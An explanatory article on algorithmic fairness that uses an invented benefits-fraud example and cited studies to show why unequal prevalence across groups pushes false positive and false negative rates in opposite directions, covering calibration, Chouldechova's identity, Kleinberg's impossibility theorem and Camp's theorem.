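# How Different Prevalence Across Groups Pushes False Positive and False Negative Rates in Opposite Directions

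## Error rates, prevalence and calibration

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two kinds, usually based on a statistical model. Benefit offices use classifiers to identify applications that may be fraudulent, banks use them to identify payments that may be money laundering, and some courts use them to identify defendants who may reoffend. An imperfect classifier flags some people who lack the property it looks for and misses some who have it. These mistakes often fall unevenly when the property is more common in one group than in another. For example, a fraud classifier often flags a larger share of honest people in the group with more fraud and misses a larger share of fraudsters in the group with less.

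Researchers disagree about how to interpret that pattern, partly because they measure it with different quantities that have similar names. An invented example with round numbers helps distinguish these quantities.

### Two groups of applicants

A benefits office receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 400 from group A and 100 from group B are fraudulent. A group's *prevalence*, or base rate, is the share of its cases that truly have the property of interest, here fraud, so prevalence is 4% in group A and 1% in group B. The office's classifier flags 1,500 applications in group A, 300 of them correctly, and 250 in group B, 50 of them correctly. Subtraction gives the remaining counts, and statisticians set out all the counts for each group in a *confusion table*.

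| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Honest | 1,200 | 8,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

A flagged fraudulent application is a true positive, a flagged honest application is a false positive, and a missed fraudulent application is a false negative. "Positive" does not mean "good" here. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that work on hiring tends to treat acceptance as the positive outcome, while work on loan default treats default as the positive outcome, which reverses the meanings of false positive and false negative.

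Dividing one cell of such a table by one of its totals gives each of the following quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | honest people flagged, out of all honest people | 1,200 / 9,600 = 12.5% | 200 / 9,900 = 2.0% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | frauds missed, out of all frauds | 100 / 400 = 25% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | frauds flagged, out of everyone flagged | 300 / 1,500 = 20% | 50 / 250 = 20% |
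| False discovery rate | honest people flagged, out of everyone flagged | 1,200 / 1,500 = 80% | 200 / 250 = 80% |
| False omission rate | frauds missed, out of everyone not flagged | 100 / 8,500 = 1.2% | 50 / 9,750 = 0.5% |
| False positive share | honest people flagged, out of the whole group | 1,200 / 10,000 = 12.0% | 200 / 10,000 = 2.0% |

In a real audit, the rows come from records, which can be wrong. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing classifiers, so defines the FPR over a group's "labeled" negatives, the people recorded as honest.

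The relevant error rate differs for applicants and investigators. If we know only an applicant's group and that she filled in the form truthfully, her chance of being flagged is the false positive rate, which is one in eight in group A and about one in fifty in group B. An investigator who opens the flagged files cannot tell in advance who is honest, so he wants to know what share of those files are fraudulent. This share is the precision, and it is one in five in both groups.

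A taxpayer who wants fraud stopped will look at the false negative rate. The office misses a quarter of the frauds in group A and half of those in group B, though it misses more in group A overall (100 against 50) because group A has more frauds. Whether a high false negative rate also harms the members of group B depends on the setting. A missed tumour hurts the patient, whereas a missed fraud spares the fraudster and costs whoever pays for the scheme.

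Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is little help here. It is 87% in group A and 97.5% in group B, but a rule that flagged nobody would be more accurate in both groups, at 96% and 99%, and would catch no fraud.

An *error gap* is the difference between two groups' FPRs or FNRs. *Error-rate parity*, which the technical literature calls equalized odds, means that both gaps are zero. At the benefits office, the FPR is 10.5 percentage points higher for group A, and the FNR is 25 percentage points higher for group B.

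### Scores, cut-offs and the ROC curve

With most classifiers, a model first gives each person a number, the *score*, and the office then chooses a *cut-off* and flags everyone whose score reaches it. *Classification* describes the best possible score as working like a lookup table that lists, for each combination of known facts about a person, how often people with those facts turn out to have the property. The best cut-off depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If they are equally bad, the cut-off that does the least harm is one half. An office willing to open five files for each fraud it finds must consider a miss much worse than a false alarm, and will set its cut-off far lower.

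Lowering the cut-off flags more fraudsters but also more honest people. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots this trade-off. Each cut-off gives one point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate, which is one minus the FNR, on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the office flags nobody, to the top-right corner, where it flags everybody. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudster has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest person. It is one half for random guessing and one for a score that ranks every fraudster above every honest person.

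Group A has an FPR of 12.5% and a true positive rate of 75%, while group B has an FPR of 2.0% and a true positive rate of 50%. Prevalence is not part of either rate, because the FPR is calculated only among honest people and the true positive rate only among frauds. A single ROC curve could pass through both groups' points, so the model may well rank people equally well in both groups even though their error rates differ. Error-rate parity would require both groups to be at the same point. This generally takes a different cut-off for each group, and the shared point must lie on or below both groups' curves.

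### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Calibration began as a standard for forecasts. A score is calibrated if 20% of the people who score 0.2 have the property being predicted, and likewise for every other value. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, where S is the score and Y = 1 means that the person has the property. The condition applies to everyone with a given score taken together, so it can hold even when the groups differ at that score. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B score 0.2, and 150 of those in group A are frauds, compared with 50 in group B. The total is 200 in 1,000, which matches the score, but the fraud rate is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) says that calibration on its own "is not a fairness concept".

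Fairness research usually requires *calibration by group*, which means that people with the same score have the property equally often whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls such a score "well-calibrated". The score need not be a probability. A risk grade from 1 to 10 qualifies if each grade goes with the same frequency in both groups, such as 15% fraud at grade 7. Benger and Ligett also require the frequency in each group to equal the score itself, but the difference matters little because anyone can replace each grade with its corresponding frequency.

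Models are often calibrated by group even when nobody designed them to be. *Classification* reports an experiment in which a random forest, a standard model that averages many decision trees, was trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. The chapter adds that calibration by group generally fails when group membership can't be inferred from the model's inputs.

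"Calibration" is also used to mean *precision parity*, which is equal precision across groups at the cut-off in use. Precision parity groups all flagged people together and ignores differences in their scores. Suppose everyone the benefits office flags has a score of either 0.35 or 0.10, and each score matches the actual fraud rate in both groups. Group A has 600 people at the higher score and 900 at the lower, so 210 + 90 = 300 of its 1,500 flagged people are frauds. Group B has 100 and 150, so 35 + 15 = 50 of its 250 are frauds. Precision is 20% in each group. If group B instead has 20 people at the higher score and 230 at the lower, 7 + 23 = 30 of the 250 are frauds and its precision drops to 12%, although each score still matches the fraud rate in both groups. Chouldechova separates the two criteria because precision depends on how each group's scores are distributed. The criteria coincide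 when the score has only two values in total.

Authors use these labels differently. Chouldechova calls precision parity "predictive parity". Benger and Ligett reserve that term for cases where false omission rates are equal as well. The benefits office meets Chouldechova's definition but not theirs, because its false omission rates are 1.2% and 0.5%. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) uses "predictive parity" for equality either at identical scores or relative to a cut-off, and a Dalhousie University course page, *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, lists "Predictive parity (calibration)" as one item. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) notes the "confusion" in the literature. A claim that a system "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether its author checked scores or flags, and whether they checked everyone together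 or each group separately.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration by group cannot guarantee that scores "mean the same thing" for everyone in any sense that matters for fairness, although defenders of calibration often say it does. The paper's subtitle refers to the reference class problem, which arises because a person belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency of the outcome. Among applicants who score 0.2, fraud may be equally common in groups A and B but differ widely between age bands or districts. *Classification* also warns that a calibrated score is not the probability of any one individual's outcome.

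### Wrongly flagged, out of how many?

In group A, the office flags 1,200 honest people. They are 12.5% of the group's honest people, 12.0% of the whole group and 80% of everyone flagged in it. People use names like "false positive rate" and "error rate" for all three percentages.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* concerns the computer system Michigan used to look for unemployment fraud. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state reviewed 22,427 of the system's 53,633 fraud findings and found that 20,965 of those were wrong. The 93 percent is therefore a false discovery rate, and it isn't enough to calculate what share of Michigan's honest claimants the system accused. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with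 Graphs* (2021) likewise cites "false positives rates around 95–98%" for bank alerts. Its false positives are alerts that investigators dismiss, so the percentage must be a share of alerts. If it were an FPR in the strict sense, banks would be flagging almost every innocent transaction.

The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the classifier flags, whereas the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are honest. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) suggests that unequal false positive rates can seem important partly because they sound like miscalibration.

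The false positive share equals the FPR times one minus the prevalence, so the two are nearly equal at low prevalence and easy to confuse. At high prevalence they differ widely, as they did in the test data for a model that Amsterdam built to find welfare applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a false positive share of 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants, which made non-Dutch applicants about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Their FPR was about 70% higher, at 43.88% against 25.86%. The false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, at 39.60% against 33.33%. The city had chosen the share as its measure of fairness, and even Lighthouse Reports calls the city's shares "false positive rates" after carefully defining each quantity.

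Ten mistakes in police use of facial recognition in London have also been reported as three different percentages. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, out of more than three million faces scanned. This is close to a true FPR, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on a watchlist. South West Londoner, a local news site, puts the rate of false alerts at 0.56%, which makes sense only as a share of alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) quotes a campaigner's complaint that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, which is eight of the ten. This is a share of the false positives, and calculating an FPR for each group would require knowing how many Black people and how many others passed the cameras. Even then, ten cases would be a very small sample,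 as the force itself pointed out.

### Gaps that point in opposite directions

One group can also have both a higher false positive rate and a higher false negative rate. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, a guide from the insurer AXA's research arm, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) use a made-up example of 63 insurance claims, in which a third of the men's claims and a third of the women's are fraudulent. Their classifier wrongly flags 43% of the women's honest claims and 21% of the men's, and it misses 71% of the women's fraudulent claims and 50% of the men's. The classifier is worse at judging women's claims, and comparing either error rate between the groups is enough to show this.

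At the benefits office, prevalence differs between the two groups. Group A has the higher false positive rate and group B has the higher false negative rate, while precision is the same for both. The dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American courts, involves the same conflict between measures. Chouldechova used a short formula to show that if precision is equal across groups but prevalence is not, an imperfect classifier cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each group. Why do the two gaps run in opposite directions, and which of them, if either, should the office correct?

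## What arithmetic proves when prevalence differs

Anyone who knows a group's prevalence, precision and false negative rate can calculate its false positive rate without knowing anything else about the classifier. So when prevalence differs between two groups, some combinations of rates are impossible. This arithmetic alone does not determine which group has the higher false positive rate or which has the higher false negative rate.

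### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with prevalence p. It contains N × p frauds, and the office flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives. Precision then fixes the number of false positives. If 20% of flagged people are frauds, the office flags four honest people for every fraud. In general it flags (1 − PPV) / PPV honest people for every fraud. Multiplying this by the number of true positives gives the false positives, and dividing by the group's N × (1 − p) honest people gives the false positive rate. N cancels out, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova used:

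FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of fraud in the group. At the benefits office, the odds are 400 / 9,600 = 1/24 in group A and 100 / 9,900 = 1/99 in group B. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1/24 × 4 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group A and 1/99 × 4 × 0.5 = 2.0% for group B, matching the table of rates.

The derivation uses only counts, so it holds whether the predictions come from a statistical model, a caseworker's hunch or a coin toss. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the resulting conflict between fairness definitions as an application of Bayes' rule.

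### What equal precision rules out

Suppose precision is the same in both groups and lies strictly between 0% and 100%. The middle factor of the identity is then the same for both. If the office misses the same share of frauds in group A as in group B, or a smaller share, the last factor is at least as large for group A. The odds of fraud are higher in group A, so its false positive rate must be higher too. The group with higher prevalence therefore cannot match or beat the other group on both error rates.

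The condition on precision matters because an imperfect classifier can have equal error rates in both groups if it never flags an honest person. Such a classifier, which is rare in fraud detection, has a false positive rate of zero in both groups and can miss the same share of frauds in each.

Chouldechova concludes only that "some level of imbalance" must exist. Opposite gaps are just one possible form of imbalance. The table below varies the number of people the office flags in group A while keeping precision at 20%. Group B's false positive rate stays at 2.02% and its false negative rate at 50%.

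| Flagged in group A | Frauds among them | FPR | FNR | Compared with group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 300 | 12.50% | 25.0% | FPR higher, FNR lower |
| 1,000 | 200 | 8.33% | 50.0% | FPR higher, FNR equal |
| 250 | 50 | 2.08% | 87.5% | both higher |
| 200 | 40 | 1.67% | 90.0% | FPR lower, FNR higher |

If the office flags only 250 people in group A, that group has both a higher false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than group B. The same is true whenever the office flags between about 243 and 1,000 of group A's members. If it flags only 200, the gaps run in opposite directions again, but now honest people in group B are more likely to be flagged than honest people in group A.

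The turning point at 1,000 arises because the true positive rate equals precision times the share of the group flagged, divided by prevalence, a formula used in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021). Fraud is four times as common in group A, so with equal precision the office must flag at least four times as large a share of group A as of the other group to catch as large a share of its frauds. It might flag too few people if it knew little about group A and could identify only a few of its members as likely frauds.

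Reich studies lending and admissions, where a positive decision is a benefit. In these settings, the group with a smaller proportion of qualified applicants tends to have a larger share of them wrongly rejected. Reich proves that a lender can avoid this only by predicting that group's outcomes more accurately or by making the group a larger share of accepted applicants than it is of qualified applicants.

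Some authors claim more than the arithmetic supports. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that with equal precision and a higher base rate, a group's false positive rate "must be higher". *Fairness in machine learning* makes the same claim about any calibrated predictor. The case with 200 flags is a counterexample to both. If every flagged person gets a score of 0.20 and everyone else gets the fraud rate among the unflagged people in their group (3.7% in group A and 0.5% in group B), the score is calibrated by group. A single cut-off of 10% then flags the same people as before, yet group A has the lower false positive rate.

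Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate their claim with a simulation in which prevalence is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. The group with higher prevalence has a higher false positive rate (26.7% versus 9.3%) and a lower false negative rate (28.2% versus 52.6%). But the simulation also makes the evidence equally informative in both groups, which the identity does not require. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that the gaps run in these directions for calibrated scores, under an added condition on how scores are distributed in each group.

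An office can keep precision equal and still choose which error rate to equalize. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that two groups can have equal precision and equal false negative rates if their false positive rates differ. The identity requires the false positive rates to have the same ratio as the groups' odds of fraud, which here is 99 to 24, or about four to one. In the case with 1,000 flags, the false positive rates are 8.3% and 2.0%.

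Closing both error gaps instead makes precision unequal. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives an example from data on criminal defendants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (charged with another crime) | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Precision | 63.5% | 51.3% |

The error rates were nearly the same for women and men, but among people labeled "high risk", the label was wrong for almost half of the women and just over a third of the men.

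### The same conflict in average scores

Judges and caseworkers often see a score rather than a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore leave out the cut-off and ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated by group, and each score equals the actual frequency of the property.
- People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
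- People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. If 100 people score 0.2 and the score is calibrated, 20 of them are frauds, and their scores also add up to 20. The same is true at every other score, so the scores in a whole group add up to its number of frauds. That is 400 in group A and 100 in group B. Now let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of frauds. By the second and third conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so

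9,600x + 400y = 400

9,900x + 100y = 100

The first equation gives x = (1 − y) / 24 and the second gives x = (1 − y) / 99. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every fraud scores 1 and every honest person scores 0.

When prevalence is equal, the two equations become one, and many values of x and y satisfy it. The three conditions can then all hold, but they don't have to. Giving everyone the same score would meet all three, though it would be useless for finding fraud. A poor classifier can still have unequal error rates at equal prevalence, as in Ruf and Detyniecki's example of insurance claims.

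Kleinberg and colleagues treat prevalence as fixed, but people may commit less fraud when they have more to lose. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response and shows that a designer can sometimes equalise prevalence by changing the stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses from the classification. If complying with the rules is generally harder for one group, however, achieving equal error rates and equal precision this way requires its members to face higher stakes than everyone else.

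The conflict remains even when the conditions hold only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that allows small departures from the three conditions. As those departures shrink towards zero, either the groups' prevalence must become nearly equal or prediction must become nearly perfect.

### How calibration links the two error rates

The average scores in this theorem also serve as error rates. The *average-score FPR* is the mean score of people without the property. The *average-score FNR* is the mean shortfall from 1 among people who have it, so a fraudster who scores 0.2 contributes 0.8. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration makes the two rates depend on each other.

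Among the 100 people who score 0.2, the scores of the 80 honest people add up to 80 × 0.2 = 16, and the amounts by which the 20 frauds fall short of 1 add up to 20 × 0.8 = 16. The two totals match at any score s, because a share 1 − s of people are honest and each scores s, while a share s are frauds and each falls short by 1 − s. Both totals are s(1 − s) per person.

Let U be the average of s(1 − s) over everyone in the group. It measures the uncertainty that remains after scoring, and it is zero if every score is 0 or 1. Dividing by the share of honest people, or by the share of frauds, gives

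average-score FPR = U / (1 − p)

average-score FNR = U / p

The ratio of the FNR to the FPR is therefore (1 − p) / p. It is 24 in group A and 99 in group B, however good the score is. Because groups with different prevalence have different ratios, they can have the same FPR and the same FNR only if both rates are zero. This is a second proof of the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. It is still possible to equalise one of the rates, as Pleiss and colleagues do by withholding information about some people at random.

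If U is the same in both groups, these formulas imply that the group with higher prevalence must have a higher average-score FPR, because U is divided by a smaller share of honest people. It must also have a lower average-score FNR, because U is divided by a larger share of frauds. With U = 0.006, for example, the FPR is 0.63% in group A and 0.61% in group B, while the FNR is 15% in group A and 60% in group B. When the property is rare, nearly all of the difference can appear in the FNR.

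The result doesn't require equal uncertainty. In this example, the gaps run in opposite directions as long as U in group A is between 0.97 and 4 times its value in group B. Below that range group B does worse on both rates, and above it group A does. A small difference in how well the model predicts each group can push the ratio above 4. If the model can't distinguish between people in group A and gives them all a score of 0.04, U is 0.0384, and group A does worse on both rates once the model removes 4% of the uncertainty about group B. With a calibrated score, group A can never have both the lower average-score FPR and the higher average-score FNR, though a cut-off can produce that pattern, as the case with 200 flags showed.

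The ratio relation does not generally hold for ordinary error rates, which come from yes-or-no decisions. For these, FNR / FPR equals (1 − p) / p only when the office flags as many people as there are frauds, because misses and false alarms are then equal in number. The benefits office flags far more people than there are frauds, and its FNR is only twice its FPR in group A and about 25 times its FPR in group B.

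The relation is also sensitive to small errors in the score when prevalence is low. Suppose group B's average score is 1.1%, but only 1% of its members are frauds. For a given FPR, the average-score FNR is then ten percentage points lower than the relation predicts. Pleiss and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the rates can depart from the relation, and this limit loosens as the property becomes rarer.

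Miscalibration of this kind does not necessarily resolve the conflict, however, because an office that overstates average risk by the same amount in each group still faces it. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker condition, that the average score exceeds prevalence by the same amount in each group. For any score, that excess equals FPR − p × (FPR + FNR), with both rates in their average-score versions. If the excess and both rates are the same in two groups, then p × (FPR + FNR) must be the same too, so either prevalence is equal or both rates are zero.

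### A calibrated score with equal error rates

These results still allow a score to be calibrated by group and have equal error rates at one chosen cut-off. Chouldechova's identity concerns precision, which can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, which can differ even when the error rates at a cut-off are equal. Stewart and colleagues warn that authors often misreport results because several criteria share the name "equalised odds".

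A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example with two groups of 50 people. A classifier is meant to detect a property that 40 people in group 1 and 10 people in group 2 have. It flags everyone who has the property, along with 2 of the 10 people in group 1 who lack it and 8 of the 40 in group 2 who lack it.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
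| Prevalence | 80% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 2 / 10 = 20% | 8 / 40 = 20% |
| Precision | 40 / 42 = 95% | 10 / 18 = 56% |
| Average score, people without the property | 19% | 11% |
| Average score, people with the property | 95% | 56% |

To make the score calibrated, the post gives each flagged person the precision in their group, 40/42 or 10/18, and everyone else zero. Within each group, every score then equals the frequency of the property among the people given that score, and a cut-off of one half flags the same people. Error rates at that cut-off are equal across groups, but precision differs, as Chouldechova's identity requires, and so do the average scores. Among people without the property, the average score (a score-based FPR) is 19% in group 1 and 11% in group 2. Among people with it, the average shortfall from a score of one (a score-based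 FNR) is 5% in group 1 and 44% in group 2, so the two gaps run in opposite directions.

The post considers such a match unlikely in practice, because the two groups' ROC curves would have to meet at exactly the right error rates. That is a fair objection when an office uses a score as it finds it, but an office that designs its own score can merge scores or assign them partly at random, and so reach points below a ROC curve. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out exactly when this is enough. A calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions at a cut-off c if, in each group, at least a share c of flagged people have the property and less than a share c of unflagged people do. An office that wants equal error rates therefore needs a pair of rates that it can reach in both groups and that meets this condition.

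If the benefits office could match group B's error rates in group A, it would flag 200 of group A's 400 frauds and 194 honest people. Precision would then be 51% in group A and 20% in group B. Among unflagged people, 2.1% in group A and 0.5% in group B would be frauds. If the office used these four percentages as scores, any cut-off above 2.1% and up to 20% would give the two groups equal error rates. A cut-off of 30% would not, because it would flag nobody in group B.

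Better data make such a solution easier to find because they raise the ROC curves, which widens the range of error rates that both groups can reach. Reich and Vijaykumar also find that the range shrinks when a decision-maker considers one kind of error far worse than the other. In the extreme case, the only options left are to flag nobody or flag everybody. A solution generally requires some decisions that differ from those based on the most accurate score. The office applies the same cut-off to everyone, but the score uses group membership as an input, so the two groups are treated differently in the score instead of at the cut-off.

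## Why one cut-off produces opposite error gaps

The direction of the gaps usually comes from how a score combines the prevalence of fraud in an applicant's group with the *case evidence*, which is everything else the office knows about her. An office that flags applicants at the same probability of fraud in both groups needs less case evidence to flag someone from the group with more fraud.

### The same evidence in two groups

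Suppose the office can sum up the evidence on each applicant in one number, x, with higher numbers pointing towards fraud. Among honest applicants, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among fraudulent applicants, the mean is 2 and the distribution is otherwise the same. These distributions are the same in groups A and B, so the evidence is equally good in both. Only the prevalence of fraud differs, at 4% in group A and 1% in group B.

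Dividing the height of one normal curve by the height of the other shows that a given x is e^(2x − 2) times as common among frauds as among honest people. At x = 1 this factor is 1, and the evidence points neither way. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of fraud before seeing the evidence by the factor:

odds of fraud = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(2x − 2)

For an applicant with x = 2.2, the factor is about 11. In group A, it raises her odds of fraud from 1/24 to 0.46, a probability of 31%. In group B, it raises them from 1/99 to 0.11, a probability of 10%.

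Now let the office flag everyone whose fraud probability is at least 20%, because it accepts up to four false alarms for each extra fraud it catches. Writing logit(p) for ln[p / (1 − p)] and solving for x gives the evidence it needs:

x = 1 + [logit(0.20) − logit(p)] / 2

Here logit(0.20) is −1.386, logit(0.04) is −3.178 and logit(0.01) is −4.595, so the office flags an applicant only if x is at least 1.90 in group A or 2.60 in group B. If an applicant's evidence lies between these two values, the office flags her if she belongs to group A but not if she belongs to group B, whether or not she is honest. It therefore flags a larger share of honest applicants in group A than in group B, and misses a smaller share of frauds.

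| Per 10,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| False positive rate | 278 / 9,600 = 2.9% | 46 / 9,900 = 0.5% |
| False negative rate | 183 / 400 = 46% | 73 / 100 = 73% |
| Precision | 217 / 495 = 44% | 27 / 73 = 37% |

The office flags fewer people here than in the earlier confusion tables because 20% is now the lowest fraud probability that leads to a flag. In those tables, 20% was the precision, which is an average over everyone flagged.

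The ROC curve also shows why the gaps run in opposite directions. Because the evidence is equally good in both groups, they share one curve, but the 20% cut-off corresponds to a different point on it for each group. The curve rises from left to right, so the point with the higher false positive rate also has the higher true positive rate, and therefore the lower false negative rate. This holds for any two groups that share a curve whenever the office flags more readily in one of them.

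Precision differs between the groups, even though the score is calibrated within each, because a larger share of the people flagged in group A are far above the cut-off. About 32% of the people flagged in group A have a fraud probability of at least one half, compared with 20% in group B. Benger and Ligett point out that a single cut-off generally makes precision unequal even if every score is the person's true probability.

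Better evidence shrinks the gaps but doesn't close them. If the frauds' mean were 4 instead of 2, the false positive rates would be 0.7% in group A and 0.3% in group B, and the false negative rates would be 6% and 12%. The office would make far fewer mistakes, but it would still miss frauds in group B almost twice as often as in group A.

The pattern can change when the evidence is stronger in one group than in the other. Suppose the frauds' mean is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The office then flags 1.1% of group A's honest people and misses 90% of its frauds, so group A does worse on both rates. If the frauds' mean in group A is 0.5, the office flags almost nobody there. The false positive rate drops to 0.006% and the false negative rate rises above 99.9%, reversing the usual pattern. In all these cases, the score is calibrated by group and the cut-off is 20%.

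### Camp's theorem

Camp's 2025 theorem, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, gives general conditions under which the usual pattern must appear. It does not assume normal distributions. It requires two properties of the score:

- *Monotone calibration*: the score is calibrated by group, and people with higher scores have the property more often.
- *A monotone likelihood ratio*: take the share of group A that has a given score and divide it by the share of group B that has that score. This ratio never falls as the score rises, and it is not the same everywhere.

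If both conditions hold and prevalence is higher in group A, then group A has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every cut-off, except those that flag everybody or nobody. The office also flags a larger share of group A. Precision and the false omission rate are both at least as high in group A as in group B.

The proof is mostly a cancellation. Let a(s) and b(s) be the shares of group A and group B that have score s, and let c(s) be the share of people with that score who are frauds. Calibration makes c(s) the same in both groups. Among group A's frauds, the share with score s is c(s) × a(s) / 0.04. Among group B's frauds, it is c(s) × b(s) / 0.01. Dividing the first share by the second cancels c(s) and leaves a(s) / b(s) times 1/4. The ratio among frauds therefore rises with the score, as it does in the whole groups.

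Each group's shares must add up to 1, so this ratio is below 1 at low scores and above 1 at high scores. Group A's frauds are therefore concentrated at higher scores than group B's, and a larger share of them reaches any given cut-off, which gives group A a lower false negative rate. The same cancellation works for honest people, with 1 − c(s) in place of c(s), so a larger share of group A's honest people also reaches the cut-off.

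The ratio must rise in favour of the group with higher prevalence because fraud is more common at higher scores. A group with relatively more people at high scores must therefore have a higher overall rate of fraud, so if the ratio rose in group B's favour, group B would have the higher prevalence.

Camp also proves lower bounds on the size of the gaps. At least one of the following must be true:

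- Group B's false negative rate is at least 4 times group A's, because prevalence is 4 times as high in group A (4% / 1%).
- Group A's false positive rate is at least 1.03 times group B's, because the share of honest people is 1.03 times as high in group B (99% / 96%).

The ratio a(s) / b(s) passes 1 at a score we can call the crossing point. A larger share of group A than of group B has each score above this point, and the reverse is true below it. If the office's cut-off is above the crossing point, honest people who are flagged make up a larger share of group A than of group B, which gives the bound on false positive rates. If the cut-off is below the crossing point, missed frauds make up a larger share of group B than of group A, which gives the bound on false negative rates.

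In the normal model, the false positive rate is about 6.3 times as high in group A as in group B, far above the guaranteed minimum ratio of 1.03. The false negative rate is only 1.6 times as high in group B as in group A. When the property is rare, the guaranteed minimum difference can be very small. An office could meet it with a false positive rate only 3% higher in one group than in the other, such as 2.06% against 2.00%.

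An auditor can check the likelihood-ratio condition from two histograms of scores, one for each group. Camp does this for COMPAS and finds that the ratio of Black to white defendants rises with the risk grade, while the grades are approximately calibrated by race. The crossing point is near grade 5, and both lower bounds hold there. The journalists who first reported COMPAS's error gaps had put their cut-off at the same place. Camp also cites evidence that models of loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions satisfy the condition. Normal distributions with the same spread satisfy it too. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the gaps ran in the usual directions at every shared cut-off.

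The exceptions described earlier all break the likelihood-ratio condition. In the case with 200 flags, some members of group A score 3.7% and nobody in group B does, but a smaller share of group A than of group B scores 20%, so the ratio falls as the score rises from 3.7% to 20%. The calibrated scores that Reich and Vijaykumar design to equalise error rates also break the condition, as does an office with much weaker evidence about group A. Calibration by group produces the pattern in combination with scores that are spread similarly in the two groups, not on its own.

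### Scores that shrink towards the group's average

Reich explains the pattern through regression towards the mean. If a model has no information about individuals, its best prediction for each person is the average. With more information, its predictions spread out from the average towards the true values, but they reach those values only if prediction is perfect. When the available data differ between groups, the predictions for each group stay too close to that group's average.

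For a calibrated fraud score this has an exact form. Let γ be the share of the variation in fraud within a group that the score explains, so that γ is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Then

average score of honest people = (1 − γ) × p

average score of frauds = (1 − γ) × p + γ

If γ is 0.4 in both groups, honest people score 2.4% on average in group A and 0.6% in group B, while frauds score 42.4% and 40.6%. In either group, the true value is 0 for an honest person and 100% for a fraud. Uncertainty moves scores towards the group's average, which is 4% in A and 1% in B, so it raises honest people's scores and lowers frauds' scores.

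Reich illustrates the pattern with a loan approval model based on US survey data from 2014. The model uses only total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict whether an adult paid rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of the year. At every cut-off, it approved a smaller share of people with at most a high school education than of people with more education. This was true both among those who paid and among those who did not.

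That model did not use group membership (education) as an input, but the gaps remained because assets, debt and income carry information about education. Reich proves that if the inputs fully account for the difference in outcomes between groups, the best predictions average to exactly each group's true mean, even without group membership as an input. Deleting the group column in that case does not change the predictions. If the inputs are instead statistically independent of group, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

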